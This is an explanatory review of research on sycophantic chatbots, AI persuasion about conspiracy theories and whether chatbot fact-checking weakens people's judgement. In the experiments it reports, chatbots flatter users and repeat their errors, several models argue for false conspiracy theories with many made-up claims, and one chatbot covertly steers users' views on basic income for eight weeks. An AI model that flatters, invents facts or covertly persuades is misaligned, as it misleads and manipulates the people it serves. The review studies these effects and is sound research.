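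*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues' standard models, given no special instructions, had no effect on political attitudes, which makes the findings less alarming for ordinary chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with an AI designed to avoid sycophancy. It therefore cannot show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

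In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a much weaker pattern. In a single sitting, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version was unmodified, an "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, and two others had instructions to be more agreeable. The unmodified version was already quite sycophantic, since on separate tests it gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

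People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of the discussions, and their average confidence rose by 0.38 on a five-point scale. Neither result differed reliably between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 3.6% with the unmodified one. This resembles the number puzzle, in which contradiction made people less sure. However, confidence also fell more often with the most sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the unmodified one, which doesn't fit that pattern. The overall difference between versions was also uncertain once Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

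These experiments measured people right after one session. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they studied close relationships, not how people test a hypothesis.

### From number puzzles to everyday questions

The number puzzle closely resembles some everyday questions. Suppose any source of caffeine would give the man in the opening example a headache. His suspicion about coffee is then too narrow, like the guess "going up by two". A chatbot could tell him about any number of real people who get headaches after coffee, and he would never learn to avoid tea. People also narrow their own searches without noticing. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people looked up the health "risks" or "benefits" of caffeine rather than its effects, and did not correct for the slant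 in the results.

The puzzle is unusual in other ways. It is abstract, little depends on the answer, and participants had no earlier beliefs about it. Both Wason's rule and the new one were also broader than the guess most people start with, so examples that fit the guess could not show that it was wrong. Nobody knows how often this is true in ordinary life. A chatbot's reply to a real question can also contain facts on both sides even if it favours one, whereas a triple carries very little information.

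Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI for about three minutes on each of some decisions, and made the others alone. The session typically took an hour.

The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Those leaning towards a higher choice, such as giving more, moved down by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and those leaning towards a lower one moved up by 0.10. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected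 the AI to drive people further apart.

A version made deliberately more sycophantic, with 77% supporting considerations, removed nearly all of this convergence but did not push people apart. The selection of evidence therefore affected decisions, as Batista and Griffiths' model implies. But a chatbot that makes 38% of its points for the other side still gives people information they had not considered, whereas the confirming chatbot in the number puzzle never showed participants a triple that contradicted their guess. The ordinary version was also fairly typical, since 102 other models gave similarly slanted first replies to the same decisions.

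### Learning to discount the evidence

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect agreement from chatbots and correct for it. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, which fits this idea. However, the weekly users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention. The effect did not change over the ten decisions, so there is no sign that anyone learned to make this correction during the session.

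Correcting for it properly is hard. Suppose a woman is 50% sure of a claim, and each relevant fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If she hears one supporting fact chosen at random, she should move to 60%. Now suppose the chatbot looked at two facts and would mention a supporting one if it could. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is false, so she should move to only 57%:

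0.84 / (0.84 + 0.64) ≈ 0.57

If the chatbot picked from ten facts, it would almost always find one that supported her view, so her confidence should hardly change. A fact against her view deserves extra weight. If the chatbot had two facts to choose from, such a fact should lower her confidence to 31%, compared with 40% if the fact had been chosen at random. In practice, she doesn't know how many facts the chatbot could have mentioned or how strongly it favours agreement.

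The two-fact example uses the set-up from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 100-round conversations with no human participants. The simulated user reasoned perfectly but at first assumed the chatbot was impartial. When the chatbot always flattered her and could invent facts, she became at least 99% sure of a falsehood about half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it.

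Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. She reached false conclusions far less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot at some levels of sycophancy. A chatbot that always invented facts to please her was less effective at misleading her than one that did so occasionally, because she soon noticed the pattern. She found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot could only state true facts.

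If a user starts out 50% sure of a hypothesis and understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Real people are unlikely to understand a chatbot that accurately, so the simulation is better evidence of how much such knowledge could help than of how well users cope.

Experiments on real people suggest that telling them about a chatbot's faults is not enough to reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot in a single sitting. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not reliably change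 how right they thought they were, though the data are compatible with a modest reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), information about an AI's accuracy likewise changed some of people's stated beliefs about the AI but made no meaningful difference to how they revised their judgements after its recommendations.

People may also notice that a chatbot is unreliable without working out why. Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback on a model that had argued for four wrong answers in a row. The participants correctly said that the model was often wrong, but they thought honest error was about as likely an explanation as an instruction to mislead. Someone correcting for sycophancy has to know why the chatbot is unreliable, because the right response is to discount its agreement, not everything it produces.

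Another approach is to prompt the chatbot for better evidence. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with GPT-4o. The more wrong items people had chosen, the more wrong items the chatbot tended to recommend, and people whose errors it repeated ended up with worse final rankings. Some participants then learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. This made the chatbot less likely to copy their wrong items in the same positions, but it repeated just as many of them overall. Their final rankings were no better than those of people who had received general training. The study was small, and everyone had made a list before asking for help.

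Withholding a guess, or at least sounding less sure of it, may be more effective. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models were more sycophantic when a user wrote "I am convinced" than when the user wrote "I believe". Among inputs that were not questions, plain statements drew the least sycophancy. Participants in the number puzzle had to type their guess before the chatbot supplied each new triple, so they could not withhold it.

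## Changing conspiracy beliefs by conversation, in both directions

Chatbots can also argue against people's beliefs. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people, are a hard test of whether this changes minds. Many psychologists thought people held such beliefs to satisfy a need to feel certain or unique, and so would resist evidence against them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, challenged this view with two experiments on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory and their evidence for it, GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and participants rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with the model. The model argued against the theory or,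 in the control group, discussed something unrelated.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that their belief had risen again. Even if the 14% who did not reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

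In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* attributes it to inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. They still report that belief fell by about a fifth and stayed down for two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

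Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a smaller effect on beliefs about COVID-19. A single sitting lowered belief by 7.9 points relative to a control group. The effect was 13.8 points when they told participants that the chatbot was a person, though this figure excludes 87 people who doubted it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no difference between calling the chatbot an AI and calling it a person. Neither result suggests that people changed their minds because they deferred to a machine.

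### Which part of the conversation matters

In a single-sitting experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) changed one feature of the chatbot or its introduction at a time. Only one change clearly weakened the chatbot's effect on their beliefs.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual version | 10.9 |
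| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

GPT-4 writes fluently with or without evidence, so fluent prose alone seems to have changed beliefs little. The version without evidence used more stories and appeals to empathy, but these did not make up for the missing evidence. Features other than evidence may still have had modest effects, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

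### Arguing for a theory as well as against it

If evidence is what persuades people, it matters whether they can tell good evidence from bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four single-sitting experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. An earlier version appeared in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

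Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false and only 2% true. The models were allowed to make false claims in every study except Study 3.

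| Study | Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 (818 people) | GPT-4o told to make only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4 (1,272 people, four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
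| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Study 4's remaining model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to support it, and belief in those theories fell by 14.0 points on average.

Participants in Study 1 rated the arguments of the model that misled them 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the model that argued against the theory, and considered the two about equally unbiased. People may enjoy hearing that a theory they found half-credible is right. However, this preference is uncertain, because the model that argued against the theory received higher ratings in an analysis that pooled all four studies.

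After rating their belief, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned that the model might have misled them. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. One participant in Study 2 was 49% sure at first that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after hearing the case for it, and 10% sure after the correction. On average, the correction in Study 1 lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level.

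This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript of the misleading conversation. People misled in ordinary life seldom get such a correction. The misled participants also still believed the theory more than those who had heard only the case against it, whose belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level. This may be because the correction addressed specific false claims rather than the whole theory.

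### Claims that people cannot check

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue that people respond to "ostensible facts", which are claims that look like facts whether or not they are true. A model can supply many relevant claims, and people cannot check them during a conversation. In Study 1, conversations typically lasted just over five minutes and contained about 13 checkable claims relevant to the theory. A participant who did nothing else would have had about 24 seconds to check each one.

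The evidence that claims need to be relevant is better than the evidence that they need to be numerous. In *Just the Facts*, the brief chatbot made about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, and was at least as persuasive. In a second experiment with 903 people, one message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A few claims that address someone's own reasons may therefore be enough to persuade them, though those claims would be no easier to check.

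A model should also persuade less when it has few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In single conversations with 472 and 1,042 believers, the model lowered belief by about 7 points relative to an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect in the 2024 paper. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on evidence and more on advice to be cautious while so much was unknown. So facts are probably not the only thing that persuades people, even if they matter most.

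### Signs of an advantage for truth

Accurate and misleading persuasion differed in a way that the average changes don't show. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The misleading model tended to persuade many people a little, while the accurate model more often led people to abandon a theory altogether. Study 4 found the same pattern.

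Part of this difference could come from the rating scale. Participants in Study 1 started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. If starting ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants had no room for a 40-point rise and about a tenth had no room for a 40-point fall. Among participants with enough room, about 10% would have risen that far and 18% would have fallen that far, so the scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the comparison was not planned in advance, and it does not show that people moved further because they recognised the truth.

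The two directions differed more in what people were willing to say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would probably post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and chance could explain each of these increases. People may have been less convinced than their belief ratings suggested, or they may have feared for their reputations.

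### Telling the model to be accurate

The instruction in Study 3 to make only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, but left the model about as good at arguing against theories. The instruction worked partly by changing which side the model took. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not do so, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average rise, r, in the remaining conversations follows from the overall figure:

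0.852 × r + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55, so r ≈ 7.8

Belief rose about 7 points less in Study 3 than in Study 2. By this estimate, roughly 4 points of that difference came from weaker persuasion and 3 from the model's failure to argue for the theory.

The two studies had separately recruited participants, whose average ages were 59 and 48, so the instruction may not explain all of the difference. But within Study 3, participants were randomly assigned to hear the case for or against the theory, and the case against it was clearly more persuasive.

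Accurate claims could still mislead. Even in Studies 1 and 2, most of the misleading model's claims were true, and belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle showed the same problem in a simpler form. Requiring every statement to be true therefore protects people only partly.

### Openness to reasons is not discernment

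People in these experiments, even committed believers, changed their minds when a chatbot gave them reasons. In *Just the Facts*, those who considered their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world moved by 8.0 points on average when the chatbot used evidence. This is evidence against the view that chatbots simply harden beliefs. Whether a chatbot hardens or weakens a belief seems to depend largely on which side it argues.

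That is also why people can be open to reasons and still fail to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose half of a group talks to a chatbot that argues for a false theory, and the other half talks to one that argues against it. Based on Study 1's figures, average belief would go from 55 to about 56. Nearly everyone would have heard reasons and many would have responded to them, but the group as a whole would be no closer to the truth.

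Participants may have followed the chatbot because they expected it to be reliable, which can be sensible, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, as this explanation predicts. But the consent form had warned that the information might be inaccurate, so participants had some reason for caution.

The comparison of persuasion toward true and false beliefs included only undecided people. Researchers have shown that a model can weaken firm beliefs in conspiracy theories, but these experiments do not show whether a model could persuade a firm sceptic to believe such a theory.

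### How long the changes last

The two-month result from 2024 is unusually good. Conversations on other subjects have had effects that faded more:

- Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect on political attitudes remained after one month.
- *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.
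- *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports that discussing a misconception with an AI reduced belief in it more than reading a textbook did, as measured ten days later. The AI's advantage was no longer reliable at a later follow-up.

Changes in policy opinions may fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs because people keep hearing arguments about policy. Someone who learns that a key piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory was false may have no reason to believe the theory again. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the follow-up periods differ too much for a fair comparison of how long the changes last.

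These experiments also do not show how long a false belief lasts after a chatbot has argued for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues could not measure this because research ethics required them to correct every misled participant straight away.

Evidence that debunking affects later beliefs is mixed. Two months after the conversations about the first attempt on Trump's life, participants who had argued with the model had about half the odds of saying that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk conversations, the debunking had no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower. Doubting a second conspiracy theory also doesn't show that people have learned to judge new claims, some of which may be true.

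### Whether repeated conversations add up

Within one conversation, later messages seem to add less than the first. In *Just the Facts*, the full conversation beat the single message by only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. We can infer little from this about conversations spread over weeks.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a longer test, but on a policy rather than a conspiracy theory. They first gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a custom chatbot. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

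Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing. The effect may have been weak mainly because the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the covert group had any conversation that mentioned basic income, and the average number of such conversations was between two and three. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on the 60% was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

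A few passing remarks over two months therefore had much less influence than one sustained argument. The experiment cannot show what several sustained arguments would do, because it was designed to give each participant at most one about basic income. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, by about 4 points for each standard deviation of use. This does not support the idea that regular use makes people easier to sway, but it compares different people rather than the same people over time.

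## Four weeks of fact-checking with a chatbot

Velez and colleagues followed people for two months, but they measured opinions about a single policy. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested how well people judged news items with and without a chatbot over four weeks. Participants were much more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone right after talking to it, they did worse at the end of the four weeks than at the start.

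AI help might weaken people's own ability to detect false news, and researchers and journalists now cite this result as evidence that it does. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, so nobody knows how the participants would have done without it.

### The same routine three times

Rani and colleagues recruited 105 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed too many attention checks, which left 67 for the analysis. They completed online sessions of about 40 minutes in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each session had three parts:

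- Before AI: participants judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake. Two were real and two were fake.
- With AI: they discussed the same four pairs with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
- After AI: they judged four new pairs without the chatbot.

The fakes were AI-generated imitations of news photographs and their captions. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the correct verdict, much as in the debunking conversations about conspiracy theories. One participant thought a genuine picture of voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake because the soldiers in it made the scene look staged. The chatbot explained that soldiers often provide security at elections, and the participant ended up 100% sure the picture was real.

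Participants' accuracy on the pairs they discussed rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points (22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 points in the three sessions). This is a best case for the chatbot, because Rani and colleagues had in advance removed six of the original 55 pairs that it got wrong. Participants therefore had little reason to distrust it, whereas in ordinary use they would have met some of its mistakes.

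### Two unassisted tests with different results

In each session, participants judged items without the chatbot before and after using it. Their accuracy fell over the month on both tests, but by different amounts.

| Unassisted test | When people took it | Change from week 0 to week 4 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | At the start of the session | −6.8 points (p = .127) | −15.3 to +1.7 |
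| After AI | Straight after the conversations | −15.3 points (p < .001) | about −24 to −7 |

Participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks before the third session. If it had lastingly damaged their ability to spot fakes, they should have scored worse on the test at the start of that session. They did score slightly worse, but chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in eight.

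The test after AI use could instead be measuring a temporary drop in attention. Someone who has just had four verdicts explained to them may look less carefully at the next picture, then be as alert as ever the following day. That would still be a drawback of using a chatbot, but a much smaller one than losing a skill.

We also can't conclude that people's lasting ability was unharmed. The plausible range for the first test includes a fall of 15.3 points, as large as the one that made headlines. Rani and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two falls differ. The difference between them is 8.5 points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors, treating the two tests as independent, gives a plausible range of about −4 to 21. The second fall may therefore be no larger than the first.

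MIT News' summary, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, confuses two comparisons. It reports that unassisted performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started", but that is the difference between two tests that people took straight after using the chatbot. Compared with before they had first used the chatbot in the study, their performance fell by 6.8 points, which the summary leaves out. MIT News also notes that Fast Company reported a 15% decline in people's unassisted ability to detect fake news.

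Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) make a similar mistake in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, where they describe participants as doing worse than at the start "four weeks later without the system". Participants had used the chatbot minutes earlier, but this wording suggests they had gone a month without it. Rani and colleagues encourage this reading in their abstract, where they warn that AI may degrade "long-term misinformation detection abilities".

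### Accepting more fakes

The drop in accuracy after AI use came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on those fell by 12.9 points every two weeks, or about 26 points over the month. Accuracy on real items fell by about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

People accepted about 26 percentage points more of the fake items and 3 points fewer of the real ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates therefore shrank by about 29 points, meaning people became worse at telling real items from fake ones. They also became more inclined to believe items in general, with acceptance rising by about 11 points when averaged over real and fake items.

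This rules out general scepticism, a familiar side effect of teaching people about misinformation. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) notes that scepticism towards true and false claims alike can reduce belief in accurate information without improving discernment. If participants had become more sceptical in this way, they would have rejected more fakes as well as more real items, but they rejected far fewer fakes.

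A general shift towards believing is harder to rule out. Such a shift should also have raised acceptance of real items, which did not rise on average. But people may already have been accepting nearly all of them. Suppose that in week 0 people accepted 90% of real items and 25% of fakes. If they then became readier to believe, with no change in discernment as measured by d′, acceptance of fakes could rise to 51% while acceptance of real items rose only to about 98%. The data are just compatible with that rise of about 8 points, since the plausible range for real items runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 9.

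The conversations may have made people more inclined to believe. Half of the conversations were about real items, and anyone who doubted one of those items heard innocent explanations for whatever had looked suspicious, such as the soldiers in Kyrgyzstan. After hearing several, people might have started coming up with similar ones for fakes. This is a guess, but it doesn't assume that anyone became lazy or dependent.

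The chatbot's method may also have been of little use in the test. The chatbot relied heavily on web searches, and one participant said it had taught them to cross-reference credible sources. But according to its instructions, users could not look anything up. If the same was true when people judged items alone, they had to spot fakes by eye, and the test could not measure whether they had learned to check sources.

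### Signs of growing deference

Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to rely on the chatbot instead of thinking for themselves. To test this, they searched the conversations for phrases typical of agreement with the chatbot or of independent thinking. Signs of agreement rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%.

Phrase counts are a crude measure of deference. "Yes" and "okay" counted as agreement, but the chatbot often ended a message by asking whether its explanation had helped, so these words may only have answered that question. "I see" was on the lists for both agreement and independent thinking. Signs of the chatbot questioning participants also fell from 36.0% to 25.7%, while participants questioned it no less than before. Agreeing more was also sensible, because the chatbot had been right about every item in advance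 tests.

The researchers also sorted participants into five groups by comparing their written comments from the first and last sessions. They classed 21% as "dependency developers", who moved from relying on themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance, and 12% as "growing skeptics", who became more critical of it. The groups were meant to be distinct, but the researchers illustrate both with comments from the same person. In week 4, this participant described having been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, which could be a sign of dependence or a complaint about the chatbot. So the percentages are a poor guide to how many people became dependent.

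Another 27% started out sceptical and came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them. MIT News reports that these people felt they were improving even as their performance declined. But the published decline is an average for all 67 participants, so it does not show that this group got worse.

### Whether asking questions helps people learn

Rani and colleagues also checked whether some conversations might have taught people something. They had a language model label the chatbot's tactics, such as asking guiding questions ("What details can you verify?"), and compared the labels with people's accuracy on fakes. Guiding questions were correlated with lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) but higher accuracy in the unassisted test afterwards (0.29, p = .047). In the university's summary, the researchers conclude that an AI can help people learn or make them dependent on it, depending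 on whether it asks questions or gives answers.

This conclusion needs much better evidence. The reported percentages imply that the analysis covered only 48 cases. Of these, 40 included guiding questions, so the comparison depends on the other eight. Because the researchers tested many tactics, a result this close to the usual significance threshold could easily be chance.

Guiding questions were also more strongly linked to accuracy *before* AI use (0.46) than after it. People who were already good at spotting fakes may have had a different kind of conversation, because the chatbot was instructed to argue with people who were wrong and reinforce the views of those who were right, which left more room for open questions with the second group. The questions may still have helped a little, since the "before" scores cover all three sessions and some of them follow earlier conversations. To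 find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers.

### Ratings that do not add up

Rani and colleagues report 4,536 ratings in total, or 1,512 for each part of the session. The design should have produced far fewer:

67 people × 3 sessions × 4 items = 804 ratings per part

In the second and third sessions, after using the chatbot, participants also rated two items from the previous session. Counting these repeats would bring the post-chatbot part to 1,072 ratings and leave the other two parts at 804 each. Even if all 105 recruits had finished the study, each part would have had only 1,260 ratings, excluding repeats.

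It would take 126 people to produce 1,512 ratings. The researchers' public code repository, *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, separates the "persuasive-condition" analyses, which produced the paper's main results, from a "two-condition comparison". There may therefore have been a second version of the chatbot whose users' ratings were included in the total, but this is unconfirmed.

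The mismatch probably does not affect the main finding. The test for the 15.3-point fall has 589 degrees of freedom, which is the number of ratings minus the number of quantities the model estimated. The model estimated a baseline for each of the 67 participants and one trend, so it must have used about 589 + 67 + 1 = 657 ratings. That is plausible for a design with 804 ratings, because the researchers left out items that participants said they had seen before. The reported 7,203 exchanges also fit the design, since at about nine per item they come to roughly 800 conversations. The published rating count still needs to be corrected or explained.

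### Other possible causes of the fall

By the third session, participants knew the routine and may have been bored with it. Boredom would probably hurt accuracy most in the last part of a session, after up to 36 rounds of conversation, which is where accuracy fell most. Participants missed more fakes but did as well as ever on real items, as they would if they were bored and clicked "real" unless something looked odd. Random guessing should have led to more mistakes on real items too.

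The fakes in the last session may also have been harder to spot. Rani and colleagues spread 49 items over the three sessions. If each session had its own set, it would have contained about 16 items, eight of them fake. If three of the last session's eight fakes had fooled 90% of people, instead of the typical 20%, average accuracy on fakes would have been 26 points lower, which is the whole reported fall. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's ability but not in the items' difficulty. Showing each item equally often in each week would have avoided this problem.

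Each person also judged only two new fakes per session after using the chatbot. The fall therefore amounts to about half a fake per person, which is too little to show which individuals got worse.

Drop-out is less of a concern for the main result. More than a third of the recruits are missing from the analysis, but their absence cannot have caused the fall because the analysis compares the same 67 people over time. Drop-out does limit who the results apply to, since people who will discuss a dozen news items with a chatbot for $8 a session may be unusually patient or interested in AI.

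### What a comparison group would settle

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same tasks without AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for how to run such studies, likewise notes that this limits what anyone can conclude about the cause of the decline. With a comparison group, the calculation would be simple:

effect of the chatbot = change in the chatbot group − change in the comparison group

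If a comparison group had judged the same items in the same weeks and fallen by 14 points, the chatbot would account for only about 1 point of the 15.3-point fall. The rest would come from boredom, harder items or something else that affected both groups. If the comparison group had stayed level, the chatbot would account for the whole fall. If it had improved by 5 points with practice, the chatbot's effect would be a loss of about 20 points.

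Trattner recommends two comparison groups. One does something unrelated for the same length of time, which shows whether using the chatbot is worse than not practising at all. The other practises checking claims without AI, which shows what people miss by using the chatbot instead. Both groups are needed because people could learn less from a chatbot than from practice without losing any skill they already had. The final test should also come after a delay, so that it measures lasting ability.

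Accuracy can fall even when people don't use AI. In *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), one group with no AI help read unrelated news and judged the same five claims twice, ten days apart. Their accuracy fell from 58.2% to 49.3%, a larger drop than the 6.8 points in the four-week study's first test.

The same problem affects MIT News's comparison with doctors who became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using AI. In that study, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Trattner notes that other things may have changed over the same period.

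### The closest controlled tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-week study with a comparison group. Two larger experiments come close, but each gave people AI help in only one session and then tested them again without it.

In the first study, Churina and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Americans to read unrelated news or use one of two versions of an AI fact-checker. One version gave a verdict with evidence, and the other guided people through the evidence. A fourth group of 321 people, recruited later, checked claims for themselves.

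| Group | Accuracy straight away | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| AI verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

The AI helped a great deal at first, and a little of the benefit remained for the same claims ten days later. On new claims, the AI groups did about as well as people who had only read the news, with no lasting gain in skill and no sign of a loss. The data are compatible with a loss of up to about 8 points in the verdict group and 10 in the guidance group, so a modest harm is possible. Because the AI groups had only one session, the results can't show the effects of repeated use.

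The high score of the group that searched for themselves is weak evidence for practising without AI. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and only 46% of them came back for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Those who returned may have been more diligent. The group's instructions also allowed any tools in the first session, so some people may have used a chatbot.

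The second experiment found some evidence of harm. Jaidka and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore to one of four groups. Three groups received corrections of false captions on genuine photographs, one through links, one through a written explanation and one through a conversation with a chatbot. The fourth received no correction. The chatbot asked a question at each of five steps and gave its verdict only at the end, so the experiment also tested whether questions build lasting skill.

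Immediately after the conversation, the chatbot improved discernment by about 0.1 standard deviations, a small gain, though the largest of the three. A week later, without the chatbot, the gain had disappeared. Accuracy in the chatbot group had also declined relative to the group with no correction, especially in India and Singapore. Losing the initial gain could by itself produce such a decline. In India, however, the decline was about as large for claims the chatbot had never discussed, which Jaidka and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that the conversation made people worse at judging new claims.

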